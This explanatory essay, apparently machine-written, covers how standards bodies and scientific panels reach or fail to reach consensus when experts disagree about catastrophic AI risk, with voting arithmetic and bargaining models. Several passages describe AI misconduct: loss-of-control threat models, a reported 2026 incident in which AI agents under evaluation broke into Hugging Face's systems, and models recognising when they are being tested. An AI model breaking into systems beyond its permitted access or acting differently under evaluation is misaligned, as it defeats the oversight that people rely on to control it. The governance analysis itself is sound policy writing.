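# Consensus Rulemaking When Experts Disagree About Catastrophic AI Risk

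## What consensus rulemaking is and what the experts disagree about

Consensus rulemaking means making rules, technical standards or scientific findings by general agreement among the participants, rather than by simple majority or by order of a single authority. Engineers have long set standards for things such as screw threads and electrical plugs this way. Governments now look to bodies that work this way for guidance on advanced artificial intelligence, but the members of these bodies disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Some believe AI could cause mass death, the collapse of societies or even human extinction. Others consider this fanciful, or too vague to write a rule about.

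### What counts as consensus

The usual definition of consensus comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and better known as Guide 2. Guide 2 defines consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any "important part of the concerned interests". The people running the process must also have tried to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

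Whether a committee has reached consensus depends largely on what counts as "sustained opposition". ISO/IEC (2026), in the Directives that govern their committees, count an objection as sustained only if someone voices it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interest concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. An objection that an expert raises once and then drops does not count. The word "substantial" excludes quibbles over phrasing, but whether a document on AI should deal with catastrophe at all is plainly a substantial issue.

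The "concerned interests" are the groups with a stake in the result, such as manufacturers, users or regulators. ISO/IEC let the committee's leadership decide case by case which groups count. For example, if two safety researchers sitting among thirty engineers object that a draft ignores a catastrophic risk, the chair has to decide whether to treat them as two dissatisfied individuals or as representatives of everyone the harm would affect.

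Objectors have a right to be heard, and the leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, though it need not succeed. ISO/IEC describe such opposition as "not akin to a right to veto", and formal votes with their own thresholds come later. A standard can therefore have consensus in the official sense while a serious objector remains entirely unpersuaded.

### Three kinds of body

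The experts on a standards committee write technical standards, which can end up close to law. ISO defines a standard, according to the health-data group HL7 UK, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Standards are voluntary in themselves and gain legal force only when a law refers to them. ISO (1976), an early edition of Guide 2, defined a technical regulation as one "containing or referring to a standard". World Trade Organization rules also give international standards a special status. In the European Union, the European Commission requests harmonised standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with EU law.

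A code of practice is a voluntary document, usually written by many stakeholders, on how to meet a legal or ethical duty. One example is the EU's code for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). A company that declines to sign it must still meet its duties under the EU's AI Act.

Governments appoint or sponsor scientific panels to assess evidence, but the panels don't make rules and their findings aren't binding. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, makes no specific policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its members describe their preliminary report as a "broad consensus",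 and no member has to endorse every point.

"Consensus" means different things for the committee and the panel. Under Guide 2, consensus depends on interests, meaning who objects and how important a group they represent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. A manufacturer's refusal to accept a clause can count against consensus under Guide 2, but it should not affect scientific consensus unless the manufacturer has data.

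### The dispute over catastrophic risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Many prominent researchers signed it, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" as grounds for global action. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that Guterres presented this as the experts' common assessment, although experts were deeply divided on it. They are still divided, among at least three positions.

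People who want regulation now most fear misuse that causes mass casualties and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. On misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the starkest argument about loss of control. He says that guaranteeing the permanent safety of a system that rewrites itself would be like writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs and keeping it that way for a century, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

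One can hold this position without thinking catastrophe is probable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried a statement from Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. He makes the more modest claim that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. According to this argument, if the harm would be permanent, a chance that nobody can rule out is reason enough to act.

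Since the summer of 2026, experts have also had an incident to cite. AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while under evaluation at OpenAI. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, researchers had long warned that control could be lost if an AI system had a goal its makers did not intend, could pursue it, and worked in a setting that did not stop it. All three conditions were present in a real system. The panel's first lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

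Others find such outcomes implausible. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner like Bengio, expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it, as they have for earlier technologies. He argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive lead, and that a personal AI assistant could screen out manipulation by other AIs much as a filter screens out spam. Other sceptics add that AI systems are designed by people rather than shaped by evolution, so they should lack the drives that make animals fight for survival or dominance. Some also see no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Of these arguments, this last one is the most vulnerable to new developments in AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled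 every four to seven months.

A related objection is that nobody can test the claim. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading voice on AI risk, for the point that detailed knowledge of today's AI cannot settle what a future human-level system would be like. Bostrom also grants that superintelligence depends on current trends continuing and on its being feasible at all, neither of which anyone can guarantee. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but sceptics sometimes overlook that it applies equally to confident predictions of safety.

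The third position is that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to harms that are already here. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), which summarizes the company's comments on the first draft of the EU code, criticizes an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks". The draft listed six systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Hugging Face wanted more attention to the harms of hasty deployment, such as AI-written code that brings down critical systems. It also suspected that the search for consensus had skewed the list, because the drafters needed measures that developers would accept and the largest developers already had safety frameworks on these topics.

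Hugging Face had a stake in the answer because it was arguing partly for smaller developers, who can less easily afford such work. Its point that effort is limited doesn't depend on that stake. Salvaggio (2026) raises a related concern in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems and so obscures their accountability. Still, one document can address both present and future harms. The UN panel's preliminary report covers both deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users and possible catastrophic outcomes. It is less clear whether a company's compliance staff would give both the same effort.

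### Facts, forecasts, evidence and values

Two committee members who disagree over a clause on loss of control may be disagreeing about any of four things. They may dispute a fact, such as whether a model ignored an instruction in a particular test. They may agree on the facts but differ in their forecasts of what later systems will do, which usually means they also disagree about causes. They may disagree about standards of evidence, meaning how much proof a rule needs and what kind. Or they may have different values, and so disagree about what is worth protecting and who should bear the burden of protecting it.

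In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure where the arguments diverge. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show, across 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, paired them, and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled everything else.

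| Subject of the root disagreement | Share of roots | Share expected from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The last column is the share each type would have if disagreements were proportional to how much the speakers talked about it. They talked a great deal about facts but disagreed about them comparatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

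These findings come from podcast guests rather than members of a standards committee, and language models did the sorting, though two human reviewers who checked the extraction step had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning. A separate project that put opposing experts through months of structured discussion also found that the dispute was more about forecasts and causes than about morals. Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who instead thinks that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

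The table has no row for standards of evidence because Koçak and colleagues did not code for them. They may well matter more in a committee than on a podcast, since a committee has to decide whether it knows enough to justify a requirement. Public health has a formal system, GRADE, for scoring evidence before it can support policy, as Bommasani notes, while the *International AI Safety Report* does not insist on peer review and relies on its authors' judgement of quality. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the report's evidence is uneven. They have robust data on harms from AI-generated media, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. Hugging Face objected to the draft code largely because it wanted plausible mechanisms and falsifiable claims, and saw elaborate scenarios instead. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster will answer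 that the decisive observation would be the disaster itself, which the rule is meant to prevent.

These disagreements need different treatment. Koçak and colleagues suggest that forecasts can change as evidence comes in and that research can narrow disputes about causes, but that conflicts over values require negotiation. A drafting group will seldom learn whether its members' forecasts were right before its publication deadline.

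### Why "speculative" is a contested word

In the most neutral sense, a speculative risk is one that people argue for from theory, experiments or trends because the harm has not yet occurred. Any unprecedented disaster is speculative in this sense. But the word also suggests guesswork, and critics often mean it that way. When Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model", it meant that there was nothing definite enough to regulate. Bengio and colleagues prefer "emerging risks", which covers both documented and uncertain harms. That term is not neutral either, since it implies that the uncertain harms are on their way.

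Both events and definitions move risks across the line. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September the UN panel, which Bengio co-chaired, defined it as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The summer's break-in targeted Hugging Face, which had called loss of control speculative less than two years before. Because people stopped the break-in, it doesn't meet the earlier definition, but it comes much closer to meeting the later one.

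### The evidence dilemma

The quarrel over the word reflects a problem of timing that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to damage in the meantime.

The UN panel uses the same phrase for only half of the dilemma, the possibility that it will be too late to act by the time the evidence exists. That half alone is an argument for acting quickly. Acting early also has a downside, which is roughly what Hugging Face had in mind when it warned of companies building safeguards "on shaky foundations" while better-documented risks went short of resources.

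"If-then" commitments partly avoid this disagreement. A developer agrees in advance to safeguards that apply only if its models show some dangerous capability, so people can sign even if they disagree about the forecast. They still have to agree on a test for that capability, and Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, committee drafts keep circulating until the chair finds a consensus or the committee decides to defer or abandon the project. If members keep arguing about whether the danger is real, the committee in effect decides to wait, even if none of them argued for waiting.

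## What the written rules do with an objection

Suppose a drafting group is working on a clause that would make developers test whether an AI system can evade human control, and one participant objects that the clause assumes a danger that does not exist. The response depends on the body. An ISO committee will eventually count votes. A chair at the Internet Engineering Task Force will ask whether anyone has answered the objection, while the people who wrote the EU's code of practice could read it and proceed without answering it.

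### ISO and IEC committees

Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, gave 5 October 2026 as the date when a common rulebook for ISO and IEC would take effect. Under it, each country votes through its national body, and individual experts have no vote. The national bodies that sign up to work actively on a committee are its participating members, or P-members.

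An objector can first act before anyone has drafted the clause, when the committee votes on whether to start the project. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to supply experts. A country that votes no must give a reason, but ISO/IEC forbid the secretariat to judge whether the reason is valid, so "there is no such danger" is enough at this stage. Expanding a project's scope later to include the topic also takes a two-thirds vote. Keeping a disputed danger out of a project is therefore easier than getting it in, because just over a third of the voting members can refuse it.

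Once a committee draft is circulating, the objector's country can comment on it, and the committee must respond to every comment. Two P-members who disagree with the secretariat's plan to move the draft forward can force a meeting, but they can't block the plan. The chair judges whether there is consensus, and if there is doubt, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter.

The next step is the enquiry ballot. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have twelve weeks to vote yes, no or abstain. They may not make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text. A no vote must come with comments "of a technical nature", and one without any technical comments is not counted. If the committee's leaders doubt that a country's comments are technical and cannot settle the matter with that country, the question goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees. A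 delegation that writes only "this danger is imaginary" therefore risks having its vote excluded. It would do better to write that the clause describes no mechanism by which control could fail, and to propose deleting the clause.

### A ballot in numbers

Under the 2026 rules, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members on an enquiry draft must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions don't count.

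If thirty P-members vote and nobody else does, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% but fails the second test, because 30% voted against and the limit is 25%. When only P-members vote, the two-thirds test never changes the result, because a draft with at most 25% against always has at least 75% in favour. The yes votes must then be at least three times the no votes, so nine opponents can block a draft with up to 26 supporters.

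| Ballot | Yes | No | Negative share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty P-members vote | 21 | 9 | 30.0% | Fails |
| Two of the opponents abstain | 21 | 7 | 25.0% | Passes |
| Two of the nine opponents give no technical comments | 21 | 7 counted | 25.0% | Passes |
| Six countries outside the committee add yes votes | 27 | 9 | 25.0% | Passes |
| Thirty P-members vote, with fewer opponents | 23 | 7 | 23.3% | Passes |
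| Three of those supporters abstain | 20 | 7 | 25.9% | Fails |

An abstention can therefore change the result. If an opponent abstains instead of voting no, the supporters need three fewer votes, and if a few lukewarm supporters abstain, a draft that had enough backing can fail. This matters for a clause about catastrophe because a country that feels unqualified to judge the danger may well abstain.

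If the ballot fails, the committee can revise the draft and try again, or cancel the project. A committee that can't agree on whether a danger is real can also publish a document with less force than a standard. One option is a Technical Specification, which is less settled but may still contain requirements. It needs only two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on negative votes, so the 21 to 9 split that defeated the standard would be enough. The other is a Technical Report, which needs only a simple majority but cannot contain requirements or even recommendations.

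A draft that passes the enquiry with technical changes normally goes to a final six-week vote under the same two tests. By then it is too late to negotiate the clause, because the committee can no longer make technical changes and keeps any comments for the next review.

A country that loses may appeal within eight weeks, first to the body above the one that made the decision and ultimately to the council board. An individual expert cannot appeal. The grounds are a breach of the rules or harm to trade or to "such public factors as safety, health or environment". That wording helps a country that wants a danger covered more than one that denies the danger, although the latter can still argue that a needless test obstructs trade. An appeal against a draft must also raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. The committee continues its work during the appeal,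 up to and including the final vote.

### Europe's weighted votes

CEN writes European standards for general subjects, and CENELEC writes them for electrical ones. Both start in much the same way. The committee's chair looks for unanimity, then for consensus. If neither seems possible, CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) let the committee decide by a majority of its members, provided it records any sustained opposition. A public enquiry follows, and usually a formal vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* explains that here too, members can only approve, disapprove or abstain.

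In CEN, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Neither counts abstentions. A 70% majority of countries that would fail at ISO could succeed at CEN, but only if those countries also met the population requirement, which ISO doesn't have. Germany, France and Italy have about 210 million of the roughly 455 million people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). If all the area's national bodies voted in a separate count, those three could defeat a clause that every other country supported.

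Such a separate count is now routine for standards the European Commission has requested, including those meant to support the AI Act. Regulation 2022/2480, an amendment to EU law, reserved certain decisions to the area's own national bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, these include whether to accept a request from the Commission, which new projects to start to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied the change to decisions launched from 10 July 2023.

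They count every ballot on requested work twice, once for all members and once for the "Blue-type" members, the group that corresponds to the area's national bodies. A standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If only the full membership approves it, it goes to the Technical Board, where the Blue-type members decide if discussion fails. A British or Turkish delegation can therefore argue and vote against the clause, but cannot block it if the area's national bodies want it.

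Losing a vote also has greater consequences than it does at ISO, whose members may adopt its standards but don't have to. When a European standard passes both counts, every member, including those that voted no, must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Members also have less room to campaign. While a document is out for a vote, CEN and CENELEC prohibit formally discussing it at official meetings or circulating positions through their official systems. In 2025 they also took exceptional steps to speed up their delayed AI standards.

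### Rough consensus on the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no members and takes no binding votes. Anyone can join a working group. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) is the best-known account of its method, though the document is informational rather than binding. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea, but the hum is meant only to show where discussion should begin.

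Consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with each technical objection. Resnick distinguishes between accommodating an objection, which means changing the text to satisfy the objector, and addressing it. The group can address an objection without changing anything, by considering the problem carefully and deciding, for stated reasons, that it isn't serious enough to stop the work. If the objector is still unhappy, the chair may declare "rough" consensus, and the objector may appeal.

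The number of people on each side matters very little under this approach. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. Because nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, and a hundred more messages of support would not create one. In another, an engineer wants a working group to use a more elegant algorithm, hears a reasoned answer, and then recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat the demand. The chair asks each of them for new information and none of them reply, so the chair can still find rough consensus against them.

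Resnick also warns chairs about two kinds of false agreement. In one, objectors give up because they are tired, although nobody has answered their objections. In the other, two camps each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, and the document ends up with both faults. A committee divided over AI risk could easily make this second kind of trade, accepting a vague clause on loss of control in exchange for a weak clause on present harms.

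*Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposes firmer rules based on these principles. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. An objection would count as addressed if the text changes to satisfy it, if the objector withdraws it or stops pressing it, or if the chair finds that it has no bearing on the merits or that the alternatives are worse. Otherwise the group would have to revise its proposal, find another way to address the objection, or defer the decision.

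A participant who objects that the danger does not exist would have to explain why, and could not rely on a title or reputation, since Nottingham and Resnick want chairs to weigh what people say and ignore who they are. The group could reply with test results, or argue that the test is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. The chair would then be judging a familiar kind of engineering trade-off. But the IETF has always preferred "running code" to theory, and neither side has any for a disaster that has not happened. If the whole dispute rests on a forecast that nobody can check, a conscientious chair may have trouble saying that anyone has answered the objection, and a single participant could hold up the clause for a long time.

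Under the proposal, a group could reopen a decision only for new information, which includes a change in the circumstances the decision relied on. The arrival of a new participant would not count, but an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 plausibly would.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments and makes no rules, so the imagined objection would have to be to a sentence in one of its reports. A government might say that the sentence assumes a danger the science does not support. The objection's chance of success would depend on where the sentence appears.

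In the procedures of the IPCC (2013), scientists write the long chapters and governments "accept" them without discussing each line. Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters and must identify competing views that have significant scientific or technical support. Governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the authors advise on whether it still matches the chapters. After that, apart from minor editing, authors may change the accepted chapters only to keep them consistent with the summary, so an argument over one line of the summary can lead to changes in the scientific chapters.

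Principle 10 of the IPCC requires governments to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they decide that consensus is impossible on a procedural matter, they follow the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the panel's parent bodies. If they disagree about the content of a report, the dissenters explain their view and can ask for it to be recorded. A lone government therefore has no formal right to strike out a sentence, but it has a good deal of leverage because the others must keep trying to win its agreement.

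The rules protect scientific dissent more firmly. Lead authors must record views that are scientifically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view", according to a rule quoted in slides from ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists. A scientist with evidence for doubting the danger can therefore expect the chapter to include that doubt. Once the IPCC has accepted a report, it also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can trace how an objection was handled in review.

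### Bodies where the drafters decide

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice for those models. The chairs wrote three public drafts and a final version. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment but had no vote, so the imagined objector would have had to persuade the chairs.

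A second check came after the drafting. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code adequately covers the duties in the Act. The objection has lost most of its force by this point, because the Act already requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code is assessed against those requirements. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may impose common rules instead. A company that still considers the danger imaginary can decline to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

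The *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair and writers discretion over its content. Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them line by line. A sceptical government therefore has much less leverage than it would at the IPCC. But because governments have not committed themselves to the wording, they can more easily disown it.

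The UN's scientific panel on AI falls somewhere in between. Its "broad consensus" doesn't bind members to every point, so a member who finds loss of control far-fetched can still endorse the report as a whole. This avoids a veto, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether one member or fifteen doubted a finding.

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN's. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, which is a much lower bar than proof. The imagined objection is the central question for this panel. The Act sets no voting threshold for alerts and leaves the procedure to a Commission regulation. The Commission chooses whether to act on an alert.

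### The bodies compared

| Body | Who decides | What can block a disputed clause or finding | Is dissent published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | The chair judges consensus, then national bodies vote | More than a third of P-member votes, or more than a quarter of all votes | No; national bodies receive the comments |
| CEN and CENELEC | The chair judges consensus, then national bodies cast weighted votes | In CEN, over 45% of votes or countries with over 35% of the voting population; in CENELEC, half the votes or over 29% of weighted votes | No; the committee records sustained opposition internally |
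| IETF | The working group's chair, subject to appeal | A technical objection that nobody has addressed, even from one person | Yes, on public mailing lists |
| IPCC | Governments for the summary, lead authors for the chapters | No formal veto, but governments must strive for consensus on each line of the summary | Yes, in the chapters and review comments; governments can ask for a record |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, then an assessment by the AI Office and AI Board | A finding that the code is inadequate | Not with the code; participants may publish their own comments |
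| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writers | Nobody outside the writing team | As differing views described in the text |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The members, by "broad consensus" | No single member | The mandate includes documenting disagreement |
| AI Act scientific panel | The panel on whether to send an alert, the Commission on what follows | The Act sets no voting threshold | The Act makes no provision for it |

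For Commission-requested work, the European thresholds in the table apply to both counts, and the Blue-type members prevail if the counts differ.

### What the texts leave to the chair

Several of these rules depend on a judgement that can't be written into them in advance. An ISO chair decides whether the objector speaks for an important interest, and an IETF chair decides whether the answer to an objection was good enough. Two chairs could follow the same rule faithfully and reach opposite results on the same clause.

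Practice can also depart from the written rules. Resnick wrote the 2014 document partly because IETF groups had begun to act as if they were voting, with some chairs declaring consensus for whichever side hummed loudest. Some rules are understood but unwritten. In July 2026 a group revising the IETF's procedures noticed that its draft did not specify who determines consensus in the final organisation-wide review. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), the group agreed that everyone understood this to be the steering group and planned to write that down.

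People disagree about how line-by-line approval at the IPCC affects the science. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, quotes John Houghton, a former senior figure there, who maintained that governments had changed no wording in the summaries for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists have increasingly challenged that view. The procedures cannot settle the argument, because a government with a political motive can phrase its objection as a request for scientific clarity.

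ISO and IEC committees are much harder for outsiders to observe than the IPCC, which publishes its drafts and comments. Journalists may not attend, participants may not comment publicly on others' positions, and the secretary must destroy any recording once the minutes are approved. If a chair decided that the objector was just one stubborn engineer, the minutes should mention the objection, but few people outside the committee would learn how the chair reached that view.

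## What theory predicts when members disagree about the danger

Whatever a chair decides, how a body's members behave depends partly on how many of them have to agree and what happens if they don't. Economists have modelled both. Philosophers have instead studied whether agreement among experts gives outsiders a reason to believe them.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. Their answer, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, depends on how two costs change with K, the number of members who must agree. External costs, C(K), are the losses a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's wishes. They fall as K rises and reach zero at unanimity,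 when anyone can refuse. Decision-making costs, D(K), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with K. The best rule is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

D, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, rises very steeply near unanimity. A coalition that needs everyone can't replace a member who asks too much, as it could if a smaller share were enough. Each member's consent therefore becomes "a monopoly of an essential resource", and the most stubborn members do best. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Winning over 80% of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them, because no single owner is indispensable. ISO's one-quarter limit on negative votes has a similar effect.

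The best rule also depends on how badly a decision could hurt a member. Buchanan and Tullock think people whose property rights are at stake may reasonably insist on something close to unanimity, however long the bargaining takes. A developer could insist on the same for a testing requirement that might keep its product off the market. People who fear a catastrophe also expect a severe loss, but from a failure to act, which a veto can't prevent.

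In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a factory whose smoke dirties the houses around it. If the smoke costs the residents more than a filter would cost the factory, the residents can pay for the filter and leave everyone better off, so the problem can be solved even if everyone must agree. If no such deal exists when bargaining costs nothing, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the harm was "only apparent and not real".

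One argument for accepting less than unanimity relies on people not knowing which side they will be on. Over many decisions, a person who expects to win some votes and lose others can accept the losses in return for quicker decisions. But members of an AI committee usually already know how they will vote on any clause about catastrophe, and winning later votes cannot make up for an extinction.

### A committee split between 10% and 0.1%

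Suppose half of a twenty-member committee puts the chance of some harm at 10% and the other half puts it at 0.1%. The harm would cause a loss of 50 units, and a safeguard costing 1 unit would prevent it. The worried members expect a benefit of 10% × 50 = 5 units, five times the cost. The sceptics expect 0.1% × 50 = 0.05 units, a twentieth of the cost, so they vote no. Under a unanimity rule the safeguard fails, even though both halves calculated correctly and would dislike the harm equally.

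Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 2% should want this safeguard, since 2% of 50 is 1, the safeguard's cost. A measure with the same effect that cost only 0.04 would pass unanimously, because even the sceptics would expect a net gain of 0.01. The worried members want a measure to avert at least 10 units of catastrophic loss for each unit it costs, while the sceptics want at least 1,000, so a measure must reach the higher ratio to satisfy both groups. The original safeguard averts 50 units per unit of cost, and the less costly one averts 1,250.

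The expensive safeguard would pass if the worried members offered to pay for it themselves. They would still expect to come out 4 units ahead, and the sceptics would have little reason to object. But they would make the same offer whether the true chance of catastrophe was 10% or 0.1%, so the deal would show only how much they were willing to spend. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not on the committee, so they could not contribute. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) adds that standards bodies don't encourage such payments. Payments between competing firms could raise antitrust problems, and they might tempt firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

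### What a veto protects

A veto lets its holders secure only the default, which is whatever happens when the group fails to agree. In the example, the default is no safeguard, which is what the sceptics wanted, so they can get it by refusing to agree.

Now suppose a regulator will impose its own version if the committee fails, and that this version is equally effective but clumsier, costing 3 units. The sceptics still think the danger is negligible, but failure would now leave them with a net loss of 2.95, compared with 0.95 if they accept the committee's version, so they will vote for a safeguard they consider a waste of money. The worried members also prefer the committee's version, which gives them a net gain of 4 rather than 2, but they no longer need to weaken it. A half-strength version that cost 0.5 and averted half the loss would leave them with a net gain of 2, no better than letting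 the talks fail.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who championed negotiated rulemaking in the United States, thought that an agency should send its own negotiator to the talks, according to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), a tribute in the *Administrative Law Review*. The negotiator could explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed, so that everyone understood the "default option".

The EU's AI Act creates a default of this kind, because the duty to reduce systemic risks applies with or without a code. A company can't escape the duty by blocking the code. It may even want a code quickly, because without one it has to guess what will satisfy the regulator. The default stops working if legislators keep postponing the duty until the standards are ready, because anyone who dislikes the duty then has a reason to delay the standards.

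### Holding out

Farrell and Simcoe model what happens when two firms back rival proposals and can't compromise. Each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Both hold out until one concedes, which economists call a war of attrition. If the group adopts a proposal of quality q, the firm that backed it gets Wq and the other gets Lq, where W is larger than L. The relative gap, v = (W − L)/L, measures vested interest.

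A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from holding out. In the equilibrium that Farrell and Simcoe focus on, the firm with the weaker proposal therefore gives in first and the better proposal wins, but only after a delay. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by the time a firm with a proposal of quality q concedes, the delay has reduced the present value of a standard to (1 − q²)^v of its initial value. If winning is worth twice as much as losing (v = 1) and the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.6, the firms lose 36% of the value by waiting. If winning is worth four times as much (v = 3), they lose 74%.

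Farrell and Simcoe therefore suggest letting a neutral participant break the deadlock, even one who can't tell which proposal is better. In the example with v = 1, the neutral participant should wait until any firm with a quality below one-third would have conceded, and then toss a coin. By then, delay has used up only 11% of the value. With v = 3, they should step in sooner, after a loss of 6%. Tossing a coin will sometimes lead to the worse proposal, but when vested interests are strong, this loses less value than waiting to find out which is better.

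Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard, but the sceptics in the worked example don't. They lose nothing by waiting, so they have no reason to concede, and a long deadlock doesn't show whose case is better. A coin toss is also harder to defend, since it would decide between a rule and no rule instead of between two acceptable rules. The regulator's 3-unit version would make the assumption hold, because both sides would then prefer either committee text, expensive or cheap, to failure.

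The side that can wait longer may not have the better proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms often want a standard more than large ones do, so waiting may favour the large firms' proposals. If everyone expects one company to set the standard, as people may once have expected of IBM in computing, its rivals may give in immediately. A safety charity that can barely afford to send one person to the meetings is probably in an even weaker position.

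### Vague, narrow and easy rules

Members who can't outlast or compensate their opponents can still rewrite the text until nobody objects. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* (2001), argues that seeking consensus this way produces bad rules because participants favour tractable problems over important ones, write imprecisely, and settle for the lowest common denominator. He also predicts that consensus will take more time and money, raise unrealistic expectations, and give people new things to fight about.

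The committee in the example could do any of these things. It could write that developers "should take appropriate steps", which the worried members would read as requiring the full safeguard and the sceptics as requiring only a paragraph in a compliance file. It could limit the clause to the few systems where the safeguard costs almost nothing. Or it could write about a different subject instead.

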